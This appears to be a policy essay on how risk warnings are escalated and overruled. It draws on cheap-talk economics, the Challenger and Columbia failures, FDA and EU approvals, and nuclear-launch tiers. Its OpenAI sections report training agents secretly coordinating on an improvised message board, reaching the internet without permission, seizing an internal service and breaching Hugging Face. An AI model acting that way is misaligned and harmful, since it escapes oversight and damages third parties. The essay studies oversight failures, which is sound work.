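A company could get the missing feedback by using the nursing trial's method. It could give the screen and the board test files with a planted flaw, such as a model with a concealed hacking ability or a safeguards report that overlooks an obvious attack, and record separately what each catches. This would produce at least rough error rates and show whether the two stages miss the same things and whether the screeners do worse when they know the board will also look. The results would probably overstate how well both stages perform, because the test would include only flaws that someone had already thought of.

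## Whether warnings reach the person who decides

After a screen detects a planted flaw, someone still has to get the finding to the person who decides. The warning can fail even if nobody lies. That person may have learned to discount what cautious advisers say, a middle manager may settle the matter without passing it on, or the first person to see the evidence may not recognize it as a warning.

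### Advice from someone who wants more caution

The standard analysis of discounted advice comes from an economics paper, Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In its model, an adviser knows something that the decision-maker can't check, and can send any message about it without penalty. The decision-maker then takes an action that affects them both. If the two want slightly different things, the adviser can't credibly report the exact fact, and can at most convey which of several ranges it falls into.

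In the textbook version, from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture, each person's loss is the square of the gap between the action taken and the action that person wanted. To apply this to an AI company, we can rate a system's danger from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and rate caution on the same scale. The chief executive wants caution to equal the danger, while the screeners want it to exceed the danger by 1/20.

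If the executive took the screeners' numbers at face value, screeners who found a danger of 0.50 would report 0.55 to get the caution they wanted. The executive would realize this and start subtracting 0.05, the screeners would add more to compensate, and the exact numbers would soon be uninformative.

Screeners can still credibly report broad categories of danger, because exaggerating by a whole category would produce more caution than they want. If they want 1/20 more caution than the executive does, they can send at most three distinguishable reports. "Low" covers dangers up to about 0.13, "medium" covers those from there to about 0.47, and "high" covers everything above. The executive sets caution at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. Screeners who find a danger of 0.40 want caution of 0.45. They truthfully report "medium", which gets them 0.30, because "high"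 would get them 0.73, which is further from what they want.

At each boundary the screeners must be indifferent between the two reports, so the caution they want must lie exactly halfway between the executive's two responses. This makes each range wider than the one below it by four times the difference in preferences, or 0.2 here. Three ranges with widths of 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 fill the scale. Four ranges would need a total width of more than 1.2, so they don't fit. If the difference in preferences is 1/4, each range must be wider than the last by 1, the length of the whole scale, so even two don't fit. The screeners then can't convey anything, and the executive picks 0.5 whatever they say.

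A summary of "low, medium or high" may therefore be as much as screeners can credibly convey, and adding labels won't help. OpenAI's 2023 framework had four risk levels, but in this example they would convey four levels of information only if the difference were below 1/24. The summary is also least precise for high-risk systems, where precision matters most. "High" covers more than half the scale, so a system at 0.95 gets the same response as one at 0.50. For people who want *less* caution than the boss, such as a product team eager to launch, the boundaries move to 0.53 and 0.87, and "low" covers more than half the scale instead.

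By the executive's own standards, letting the screeners decide would be better than asking their advice. With three reports, the executive's typical error (the root mean square) is about 0.13. If the screeners made the decision, the result would always be 0.05 more cautious than the executive wanted. Even if the screeners were 1/4 more cautious than the executive, letting them decide would be slightly better, with an error of 0.25 instead of 0.29. However, the screeners in this example know everything that matters, whereas real ones don't know how three months' delay would affect a hospital.

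The example also gives executives a respectable reason to appoint advisers who share their attitude to risk, because more information reaches executives when the two attitudes are closer. The same reasoning favors a final decision-maker who is about as cautious as the screeners. An independent board may fit that description better than a chief executive under pressure to launch.

All of this applies only to claims that the listener can't check. The listener can check a log of the four break-ins in the invented case without having to trust anyone. A screen can therefore avoid much of the problem by sending its evidence along with its category, as long as someone passes that evidence all the way up.

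### The night before Challenger

NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joint had stiffened in the cold.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the launch decision through four levels. Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, was at the bottom. Above it were project managers at NASA's Marshall center, then Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, and finally Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight.

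At 2 p.m. on January 27, the team managing the mission discussed the freezing forecast and asked its members to call if problems came up. Half an hour later, Thiokol's engineers in Utah met because the forecast was far colder than anything their data covered. Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site, asked his colleagues to make sure this was an engineering decision, not a program management decision.

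Thiokol raised its concern with Marshall in a telephone conference at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood the company to be recommending a delay and thought Aldrich should know. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle project there, was on the same call but understood only that some questions needed looking into. Reinartz later confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich's level.

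In a second conference that evening, Thiokol recommended in writing against launching below 53°F. The forecast for launch time was 26°F. Marshall's managers attacked the recommendation, and one of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers took a break to confer in private, and one of them told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation over the engineers' objections. They sent NASA a signed message supporting a launch, without mentioning that the engineers still opposed it.

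Moore and Aldrich didn't know about the first recommendation or the continuing opposition. They also didn't know that in July 1985 Mulloy had formally restricted launches because of the O-rings and then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no mention of the problem in the several inches of paper that certified the shuttle as ready. In its chapter on the history of the joint, the commission found that NASA had played the problem down in management briefings even as the problem grew.

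The officials who decided on the launch did hear one warning directly, from Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself. Rockwell was worried about ice on the launch pad, but the officials didn't clearly understand that it considered the launch unsafe.

The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials who approved the launch would have done so if they had known all the facts. This is plausible, because overruling a contractor's written objection takes much more nerve than approving a launch without knowing about the objection. However, officials testifying after a disaster have strong reason to agree with the commission's conclusion.

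A warning that must pass through several people can easily get lost, even when each person usually passes it on. If four people each pass it on 90% of the time, it arrives 66% of the time. At 80% each, it arrives 41% of the time. Before the Challenger launch, the people in the middle were even less likely to pass warnings on, because they wanted to launch and to keep their customer happy.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA eventually lost two in 135 flights. A certificate of readiness can hide a thousandfold disagreement about risk, because the engineer and the manager may both be willing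 to sign it.

### The pictures of Columbia

Before NASA's second shuttle disaster, nobody collected the evidence that engineers wanted. A piece of foam hit Columbia's left wing during launch on January 16, 2003. Engineers couldn't tell from the launch film how bad the damage was, and wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for pictures, none of which succeeded. One manager had already contacted the Defense Department when Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, had the request withdrawn. Ham had asked around about who needed the pictures, but her question never reached the engineers who did. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but didn't send it up the chain of command. Columbia broke apart on its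 return on February 1, killing its crew of seven. The board later concluded that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if NASA had understood the damage early in the flight.

The engineers needed the pictures to show that the wing was damaged, but they had to show the damage before they could get the pictures. Managers could honestly tell their superiors that nobody had found a serious problem.

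An AI company could create the same problem by requiring screeners to prove that a system is dangerous before they may spend time and computing power on a better test. The people who are worried should be able to order the test themselves, at least up to some budget. The technical authority that the board recommended after the accident would have let Rocha take the request to someone other than the managers who had turned it down.

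### OpenAI between June 27 and July 7

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 happened at a company that had a safety committee, an advisory group and automatic alarms. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on August 26, lets readers trace much of what people there knew beforehand.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew, as far as the public record goes |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | AI agents in training were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team that saw some of it |
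| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders linked the activity to a test of hacking ability | On-call staff, who advised that they didn't have to stop the test |
| July 5–6 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and took it offline | The leaders of incident response, who didn't know about the agents' messages or grasp their significance |
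| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | OpenAI doesn't appear to have said who approved this |
| July 11–13 | The agents broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| July 19–20 | Another alarm led OpenAI to connect its agents to the breach | Responders, then executive leadership |

The on-call staff who looked into the June alarm had traced it to a test of hacking ability. Such a test is supposed to produce hacking, so suspicious activity from one can easily seem explained. The staff had also noticed that the agents were using an improvised message board. It's harder to excuse that the leaders handling a much more serious incident eight days later were unaware of this. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, later wrote on X that investigators had been working that day from a completely different theory.

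Crawford and Sobel's model doesn't fit this case well. No public evidence suggests that anyone distorted or withheld the June finding, and on-call staff had little to gain from doing so. OpenAI acknowledged that such behavior doesn't always fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer looking for a human intruder may be relieved to find a test program instead. An AI alignment specialist would probably have been alarmed, but the company had no clear rule requiring the engineer to call one.

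The people on call on June 27 in effect accepted a risk on behalf of Hugging Face and others without realizing there was a decision to make. The question doesn't seem to have reached an executive, so none overrode them. Resuming the tests on July 7 was the more serious mistake, because by then OpenAI had found that agents controlled part of its infrastructure. The June finding would have been most useful at that point.

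OpenAI missed or didn't act on several warning signs, according to Axios' summary of the company's findings in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

### What the leadership and the SSC knew

OpenAI says its teams reported regularly to executive leadership once they had identified the scope of the activity, which suggests the reports began around July 20. No public evidence shows that the chief executive knew about the June alarm or the decision to resume testing.

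The earliest public date for the Safety and Security Committee's (SSC) involvement is July 24, when OpenAI announced that the committee was overseeing its review. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes the statement. The committee may have heard about the incidents earlier, but OpenAI's technical report describes its oversight role only in general terms and doesn't appear to give the date of its first briefing. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose how it had kept the committee informed as the incidents came to light and what the committee did in response.

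An outside review might have settled the question, but OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore covers the agents' behavior in detail but leaves out the advice of June 27, so the public has only OpenAI's account of that decision. OpenAI could extend the review back to May with little effort, and it would learn more from a study of its own ten days of inaction than from another study of the agents.

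To repair its escalation process, the company is listing the behaviors that staff must report upward, including unauthorized coordination between agents, and specifying who may pause or restart affected work. It estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

A page helps only if the person who gets it doesn't explain it away. Even under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff needn't pause anything if they conclude the alarm is false. The June alarm was accurate, but its cause looked harmless, and a tired engineer might well call that a false alarm. The list of reportable behaviors is the better protection, because the engineer doesn't have to judge whether a listed behavior matters.

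### Three dismissals and a resignation

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Mikita Balesni had also studied whether the company can still monitor its models' reasoning, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead its work on safety cases.

On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the Mission Advisory Council. They argued that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts. They wanted OpenAI to avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor, state clearly how employees may work with other organizations, and keep its promise to bring in outside auditors. They also denied leaking information about Astra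 to a journalist.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It didn't publish details.

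The three give different explanations for their firings. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which he regarded as his job. The reason given for Wang's firing was that she had opened an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. The letter also says she reported the mistake within minutes. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

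Outsiders can't tell who is right, and both sides could be partly right. Korbak and colleagues themselves say the company was developing its policies during the investigation, and an employee can break a rule in good faith while the rules are still being worked out. The effect on future warnings depends less on the true reasons than on what the remaining staff believe. Someone who thinks Korbak lost his job for talking to METR will be more careful about doing the same. Employment privacy may prevent OpenAI from explaining the individual cases, but it could still publish its rules for dealing with outside evaluators, as the letter requested.

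David Robinson resigned at about the same time, after three and a half years at the company. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. TechCrunch, which Bot Mutiny was summarizing, reported no connection between his resignation and the dismissals.

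Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for major launches, so few people were better placed to see how findings became public documents. He reportedly complained that people who are always preparing the next launch have too little time to find the problems they should warn about, not that anyone suppressed a warning. No reporting channel can fix that lack of time.

### A direct line to the board

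The most obvious remedy for what happened before Challenger is to let technical staff bypass their managers. If Thiokol's engineers had been able to call Moore, neither their own managers nor Reinartz could have stopped the warning. If each handover is 90% reliable, a warning that needs four handovers gets through 66% of the time, and one that needs a single handover gets through 90% of the time.

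OpenAI already has some contact of this kind. According to the letter, Balesni was discussing his monitoring work with board members and senior executives. But informal contact depends on who happens to know whom. OpenAI's directors, for example, learned about the GPT-4 tests in India from an employee in a hallway. A formal channel would let SAG's members and the leaders of the testing teams brief the SSC without an executive in the room.

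Direct access wouldn't have helped on June 27, because the people who had the information didn't think it was worth escalating. A part-time committee without known staff also can't read every alarm. It would do better to receive a few kinds of report automatically, such as any decision to restart tests after a security compromise. The SSC would then have heard about the July 7 decision even if everyone involved thought it was routine.

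### Dissent on the record

Recording dissent fixes a different problem, in which a recommendation reaches the person who decides without the disagreement behind it. Thiokol's final message to NASA gave the company's position but left out its engineers' objections. A rule that every recommendation must list the specialists who disagree, with their reasons, would have made the message much less reassuring. NASA had learned to record dissent by 2006, when two officials objected to a launch in writing and the administrator openly overruled them.

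At OpenAI, the rule could require SAG to attach each member's estimate of the danger to its recommendation. For the invented model, the chief executive would then see how widely the screeners disagreed, not just the group's 5% estimate. The executive would also have to sign a statement confirming that they had read the dissents, which would make it hard to claim ignorance later.

Because objecting is easy, though, screeners who fear blame may object to every launch to protect themselves. Executives will then discount the objections, as the decision-maker in Crawford and Sobel's model discounts exaggerated numbers. Asking dissenters for a probability and the evidence behind it makes defensive objections easier to spot, particularly if someone compares their past estimates with what happened.

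Someone must also be willing to write the dissent down and send it. Rocha did only the first.

### Protection from retaliation

Protected reporting addresses employees' fear of retaliation. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* bans retaliation against employees who report problems and confirms their right to go to government agencies, including the California attorney general. Since 2024, employees have also had a 24-hour anonymous reporting line. The policy treats AI safety concerns separately from ordinary misconduct. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, called it the most comprehensive public commitment from any frontier company, at a time when xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta hadn't published their policies.

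California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell state or federal authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a serious danger. The law also requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter.

These protections are most useful to someone who knows that something is wrong and expects to be punished for saying so. They don't fit the October dispute well, because OpenAI says it dismissed the three for mishandling information, not for reporting a danger, and METR isn't one of the recipients that the California law covers. That law was written for formal disclosures, so it does little to help an employee who wants to discuss a worrying test result with an outside evaluator.

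The channels are also slow. Ten days passed between the June alarm and the decision to resume testing, so a quarterly report would probably have reached the directors after the breach. And most engineers who have doubts about a test don't think of themselves as whistleblowers. Reinartz and Lovingood heard the same telephone call and disagreed about whether it contained a warning.

### Assessors inside the company

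Outside assessors can help when insiders have stopped noticing a problem or when the company controls the only account of it. In November, OpenAI's embedded assessors began a pilot, the first attempt to place outside assessors inside the company for more than a single investigation.

Their assignments cover problems similar to those that occurred in the summer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether the company's own tests catch deception and similar behavior. If such a team had been following internal tests in June, it might have recognized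 the agents' message board as a reason to stop.

Outside evaluators can pass on a concern only if they have heard about it. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

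The approved list is the worst of these limits. A nervous engineer is unlikely to talk to an outsider who must first notify the company, especially after the October dismissals. OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, but it could protect them by controlling what an assessor may publish, while letting any employee speak to the assessor in confidence.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that people should welcome a voluntary program with credible partners but still point out that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems fair. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so outsiders should at least learn what the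 company withheld from Apollo.

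## What happened when public authorities overruled their technical advisers

A decision-maker can understand a warning and still reject it. AI companies' record of such overrides is short and mostly private. Public authorities have a longer one because, in several fields, experts have for decades assessed products while someone else decided whether to approve them. The rules for what happens when the two disagree differ between medicines, genetically modified crops and launches of nuclear material.

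### A health secretary overrules the drug regulator

The FDA, the American drug regulator, judges whether a medicine is safe and effective, and whether people can use it without seeing a doctor. The health secretary, a political appointee, heads the government department that includes the FDA, but secretaries had normally left decisions on individual drugs to the agency.

In February 2011 the manufacturer Teva applied to sell Plan B One-Step, a single-pill emergency contraceptive, to buyers of any age without a prescription. At the time, girls under 17 needed a prescription and everyone else had to ask a pharmacist. According to *Tummino v. Hamburg*, by the Center for Reproductive Rights, a campaign group involved in the case, the FDA's commissioner announced on December 7 that the agency was prepared to approve the application. The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, directed the agency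 to refuse it. She said Teva's data hadn't convinced her that the pill should be sold without a prescription to girls of all ages, because some girls can become pregnant at 11 and the studies hadn't covered the youngest.

Five days after the override, the FDA also rejected a separate petition to lift the restrictions on an older, two-pill version. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York later found that the secretary's action had clearly prompted this refusal, although the agency had tried to make it look like the result of an independent review. After an open override, others can still read what the experts found, but here the experts presented the politician's conclusion as their own. That causes the loss of credibility that the 1983 report on risk assessment had warned about.

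According to the opinion in *Tummino v. Hamburg* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York), the plaintiffs in the court case were women's health groups, individual women, and minors with their parents, not Teva. They had been suing since 2005 over an earlier refusal, and Judge Edward Korman had ruled in their favor in 2009. In April 2013 Korman struck down the restrictions as arbitrary and capricious and called Sebelius's intervention "politically motivated", as FDA Law Blog's *Federal Court Orders FDA to Approve OTC Emergency Contraception Without Restrictions* (2013) reports. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes him doubting that the secretary had the power to issue the order. The government announced on June 10 (JURIST's *Increased Access to Emergency Contraception in Tummino is Good Policy*, 2013) that it would drop its appeal, and the FDA approved the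 pill for all ages later that month.

The override lasted 18 months. Emergency contraception works best within about three days of sex, so the delay from having to find a doctor first could make it less likely to work. No known safety problem has since justified Sebelius's caution.

Sebelius may still have had a reasonable concern. Whether an 11-year-old should be able to buy this drug without an adult involved is partly a question of values, and an elected government has a better claim to answer it than a panel of pharmacologists. But drug law directed the FDA to consider safety and effectiveness, and Sebelius presented her objection as a gap in the data. Korman, the judge, couldn't decide what 11-year-olds should be allowed to buy, but he could check whether the FDA normally demanded such data from other manufacturers, and it didn't.

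### How often the FDA departs from its own advisers

The FDA can also put a drug before a committee of outside experts, who discuss it in public and usually vote, but the agency doesn't have to follow the vote. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, followed 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency had acted in line with 88% of them by November 2022. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* puts the figure at 85% for 88 meetings. Older studies found that the FDA disagreed more often, departing from 22% of votes between 2008 and 2015 and from 28% of committee decisions on new drugs between 1997 and 2006.

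High agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees doesn't prove that the committees have much influence. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may be predicting what the FDA was already going to do, or the agency may organize a committee to favor the answer it wants.

When the FDA and its advisory committees disagree, the FDA is usually the more permissive. It had approved 20 of the 60 new drugs that a committee voted against, and had failed to approve only 5 of the 147 that a committee supported. But many of those 20 approvals were overrides only in a weak sense. The median gap between a negative vote and approval was 700 days, compared with 74 days after a positive vote, and companies can collect a lot of new evidence in two years. Within one year of the vote, the agency had approved only 8 of 66 drugs that committees had voted against.

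The FDA rarely asked the advisers to look at the new evidence. It did ask them again about six drugs they had voted against, and they changed their minds about all six. One of these was dapagliflozin, now a common treatment for diabetes. The agency presumably chose the drugs with the strongest new evidence, so the advisers might have been harder to persuade about the others. Still, a second vote takes a few months and can lead advisers to agree with a decision that would otherwise have overruled them.

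### Aducanumab and selinexor

The best-known case of an agency overruling its advisory committee is the FDA's approval of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Its manufacturer, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because they appeared to be failing. A later analysis of fuller data found that in one trial, patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, but it found no benefit in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven said no and one was uncertain.

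The FDA approved aducanumab the following June, but on different grounds. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and the agency decided that this was reasonably likely to help them. The agency used accelerated approval, which requires the company to confirm the benefit in a later trial. It hadn't asked the committee to vote on this argument. Three of the advisers resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* attributes part of the outrage to how rarely the agency disagrees with its outside experts.

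To its credit, the FDA published its reasoning, including the objections of its own statisticians. But a public vote by advisers does little to constrain an authority that can base its decision on a question the advisers were not asked.

The European Union's medicines regulator refused to approve aducanumab, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay for it only in clinical trials. Biogen withdrew the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial, so we will probably never know whether it worked. The FDA's theory about amyloid was plausible, since two similar drugs later slowed the disease modestly in trials. But patients took a real risk on weak evidence. In the original trials, brain scans showed swelling or small bleeds in about four in ten patients on the high dose, mostly without serious symptoms.

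The FDA's decision on selinexor, a drug for a blood cancer, turned out better. In 2019 the committee advised the agency to wait for the results of a trial already under way, but the agency approved the drug without waiting. The trial succeeded the next year, so the override had let some very sick patients get the drug earlier. In both cases the FDA was counting on evidence it didn't yet have. The selinexor results were months away, while Biogen had until 2030 to produce its results and gave up before then. An override is easier to defend if evidence will soon show whether it was right and the authority has committed to act on that evidence.

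An authority can also avoid overruling its advisers by not consulting them. The FDA held 50 advisory meetings on drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021. McKenzie (2026), in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, reports an investment bank's count of seven in 2025. The agency went against three of the seven, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024. Seven is a small sample, and at the earlier rate three or more departures would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The fall in the number of meetings is harder to attribute to chance. According to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, the head of the agency's drug center, George Tidmarsh, wanted to stop holding votes on individual drugs, saying "I don't think they're needed."

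The complaint has some substance. According to the National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, an FDA official told reporters that committees are slow and costly and that members don't do their homework. Meetings resumed in 2026 after a nine-month gap, but BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* calls the restart narrow. In November the agency also appeared to have paused publication of its letters explaining to companies why it rejected a drug (Liu (2026), *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). A record of few overrides means little if the authority decides when to seek advice and what to publish. OpenAI's leadership, which can act without hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, has the same freedom.

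### Crops that neither side can outvote

In the European Union, a company that wants to sell a genetically modified crop applies for a ten-year authorization. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), an expert agency, compares the crop with its conventional counterpart, looking for toxins, allergens, nutritional differences and harm to the environment. EFSA publishes its opinion, and the public has 30 days to comment.

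The European Commission, the EU's executive, then drafts a decision. It may consider legitimate factors other than safety, but it must explain any difference between its draft and EFSA's opinion. Representatives of the member states vote on the draft. They need a qualified majority to approve or reject it, which means at least 55% of the states with at least 65% of the EU's population. If there is no qualified majority either way, the draft goes to an appeal committee with the same voting rule. If that committee also deadlocks, the Commission decides.

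Deadlock is the normal result. Four or more states with over 35% of the population can prevent a qualified majority for or against a proposal by abstaining. In April 2015 the Commission reported that the states had never reached a qualified majority either way on a genetically modified food or feed since the current law took effect in 2003. The EU had still authorized 58 such products. In 2015 and 2016, the Commission adopted 17 decisions after deadlocks over genetically modified crops and other sensitive products, such as the weedkiller glyphosate.

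So for imported food and animal feed, the experts nearly always prevail, and governments that dislike the result can tell their voters that Brussels imposed it. In 2017 the Commission proposed publishing each country's votes in the appeal committee, which would have made that claim harder to make, but the reform stalled.

The European Commission effectively overruled the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) on the cultivation of an insect-resistant maize called 1507, without ever issuing a decision that contradicted it. The American seed company Pioneer applied to grow the maize in 2001, and EFSA gave a favorable opinion in 2005. The Commission then failed for years to move the application forward, which an EU court ruled unlawful in 2013. When the states voted in February 2014, 19 of the 28 opposed the maize and five supported it, but the opponents fell short of a qualified majority. The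 Commission could have approved the maize but didn't, even after another deadlock in 2017.

The court also enforces the procedure when the Commission approves a product. In 2010 the Commission authorized Amflora, a potato modified to produce industrial starch. It relied on a new EFSA opinion, in which two experts dissented over an antibiotic resistance gene, but didn't send its revised draft back to the member states, so the court annulled the authorization in 2013. By then the manufacturer, BASF, had taken the potato off the European market.

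On health, the later evidence favors EFSA. In 2016 a review by the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the genetically modified crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. But many governments objected to things that EFSA doesn't assess, such as the effect on small farmers. A 2015 law let each state ban cultivation on its own territory for reasons such as land use or agricultural policy, so governments no longer had to dispute the science to get the result they wanted. Seventeen countries and several regions used the law within months. National bans work for crops because each country can set rules for its own fields. They would do much less against a hacking tool that anyone can use across a border.

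### Tiers for launching nuclear material

Some spacecraft generate electricity from the heat of plutonium, and a few designs use a nuclear reactor, so a launch accident could expose people on the ground to radiation. Ambrose (2019), in *White House Overhauls Launch Approval Process for Nuclear Spacecraft*, writes that a 1977 directive required the President's approval for practically every such launch. A White House official told Ambrose that the safety reviews took four to seven years and cost at least $40 million each. The official complained that, because no guideline defined an acceptable risk, the practice was to "analyze and analyze until you run out of time". Forsbacka and Helton (2024), in *Evolution of NASA’s Nuclear Flight Safety program to infuse risk leadership*, add that each mission had its own review panel, so what counted as acceptable risk depended partly on who was on it.

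In August 2019 President Trump replaced this procedure with three tiers, set out in the White House's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems*:

| Tier | Launches it covers | Who authorizes a government launch |
|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive material up to 100,000 times a standard quantity called A2 | The head of the agency sponsoring the mission |
| II | More material than that, or at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an accident exposing a member of the public to 5 to 25 rem, or a reactor fueled with uranium enriched to less than 20% | The head of the sponsoring agency, after an interagency safety review |
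| III | At least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an accident exposing a member of the public to more than 25 rem, or a reactor with any other nuclear fuel | The President, though the White House science director may authorize civilian missions |

A2 comes from international transport rules and adjusts for how hazardous each radioactive substance is. A rem is a unit of radiation dose. People in the United States receive about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources, and the limit for radiation workers is 5 rem a year.

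The memorandum has a separate guideline for tolerable risk, under which the chance of an accident exposing anyone to more than 25 rem should not exceed 1 in 100,000. That is ten times the probability at which a launch needs the President's authorization, so a mission with a 1 in 500,000 chance would meet the guideline and still need that authorization. The margin is sensible because a launch that exceeds the limit would still go to the President even if its risk had been underestimated by a factor of a few.

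A standing board drawn from several agencies reviews the safety analysis for the upper two tiers. It looks for gaps but doesn't do its own calculations. It starts once the mission has a basic design, when changes are still easy to make. Its report is advisory. In Tier II, the agency head must consider the report but can launch anyway.

The tiers have two weak points. The sponsoring agency is responsible for the analysis that determines the tier, so an estimate of 1 in 1.1 million leaves the decision with the agency, while 1 in 900,000 sends it to the White House. The Secretary of Transportation also decides on commercial launches in all three tiers, so a government launch may need the President's authorization when an equally hazardous commercial launch does not.

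The new rule has had little use so far. Forsbacka and Helton report that the launch decision for the Mars 2020 rover was made under it, although most of the safety review had followed the old one. The rover launched safely. There appears to be no public case of an agency head or a President approving a launch over the board's objections.

A harder test may come with SR-1 Freedom, a nuclear-propelled spacecraft that NASA hopes to send to Mars in December 2028, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NASA and Radiant selected to receive HALEU* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* describes its fuel as a type enriched to between 5% and 20%, which would put the launch in Tier II unless the analysis shows a large enough chance of a high radiation dose. In Tier II, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, would decide whether to launch. Isaacman, who hopes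 the mission will be the first of many, would be in much the same position as a chief executive deciding whether to release the company's own AI model.

The tiers appear to have survived two later policies. In April, the White House (2026) told agencies to look for efficiencies in launch approval, such as accepting one another's safety analyses. *The National Space Transportation Policy* (White House, 2026), from August, overrides earlier memoranda where they conflict, but it doesn't mention nuclear payloads.

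### Conditions that make an override safer

None of these procedures has everything one might want:

| | Expert advice is public | Decision-maker gives written reasons | A court can review the decision | A rule determines which cases go up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency contraception, 2011 | Yes, on the day of the override | Yes | Yes, and it reversed the decision | No |
| Aducanumab, 2021 | Yes, but on a different question | Yes, after the approval | In principle, though no court ruled on it | No, the FDA chooses when to ask |
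| EU crops | Yes, before the vote | Yes, if the Commission's draft differs from EFSA's opinion | Yes | Yes, every application |
| Nuclear launches | The memorandum doesn't require it | The memorandum doesn't require it | The memorandum creates no right to sue | Yes, the tiers |

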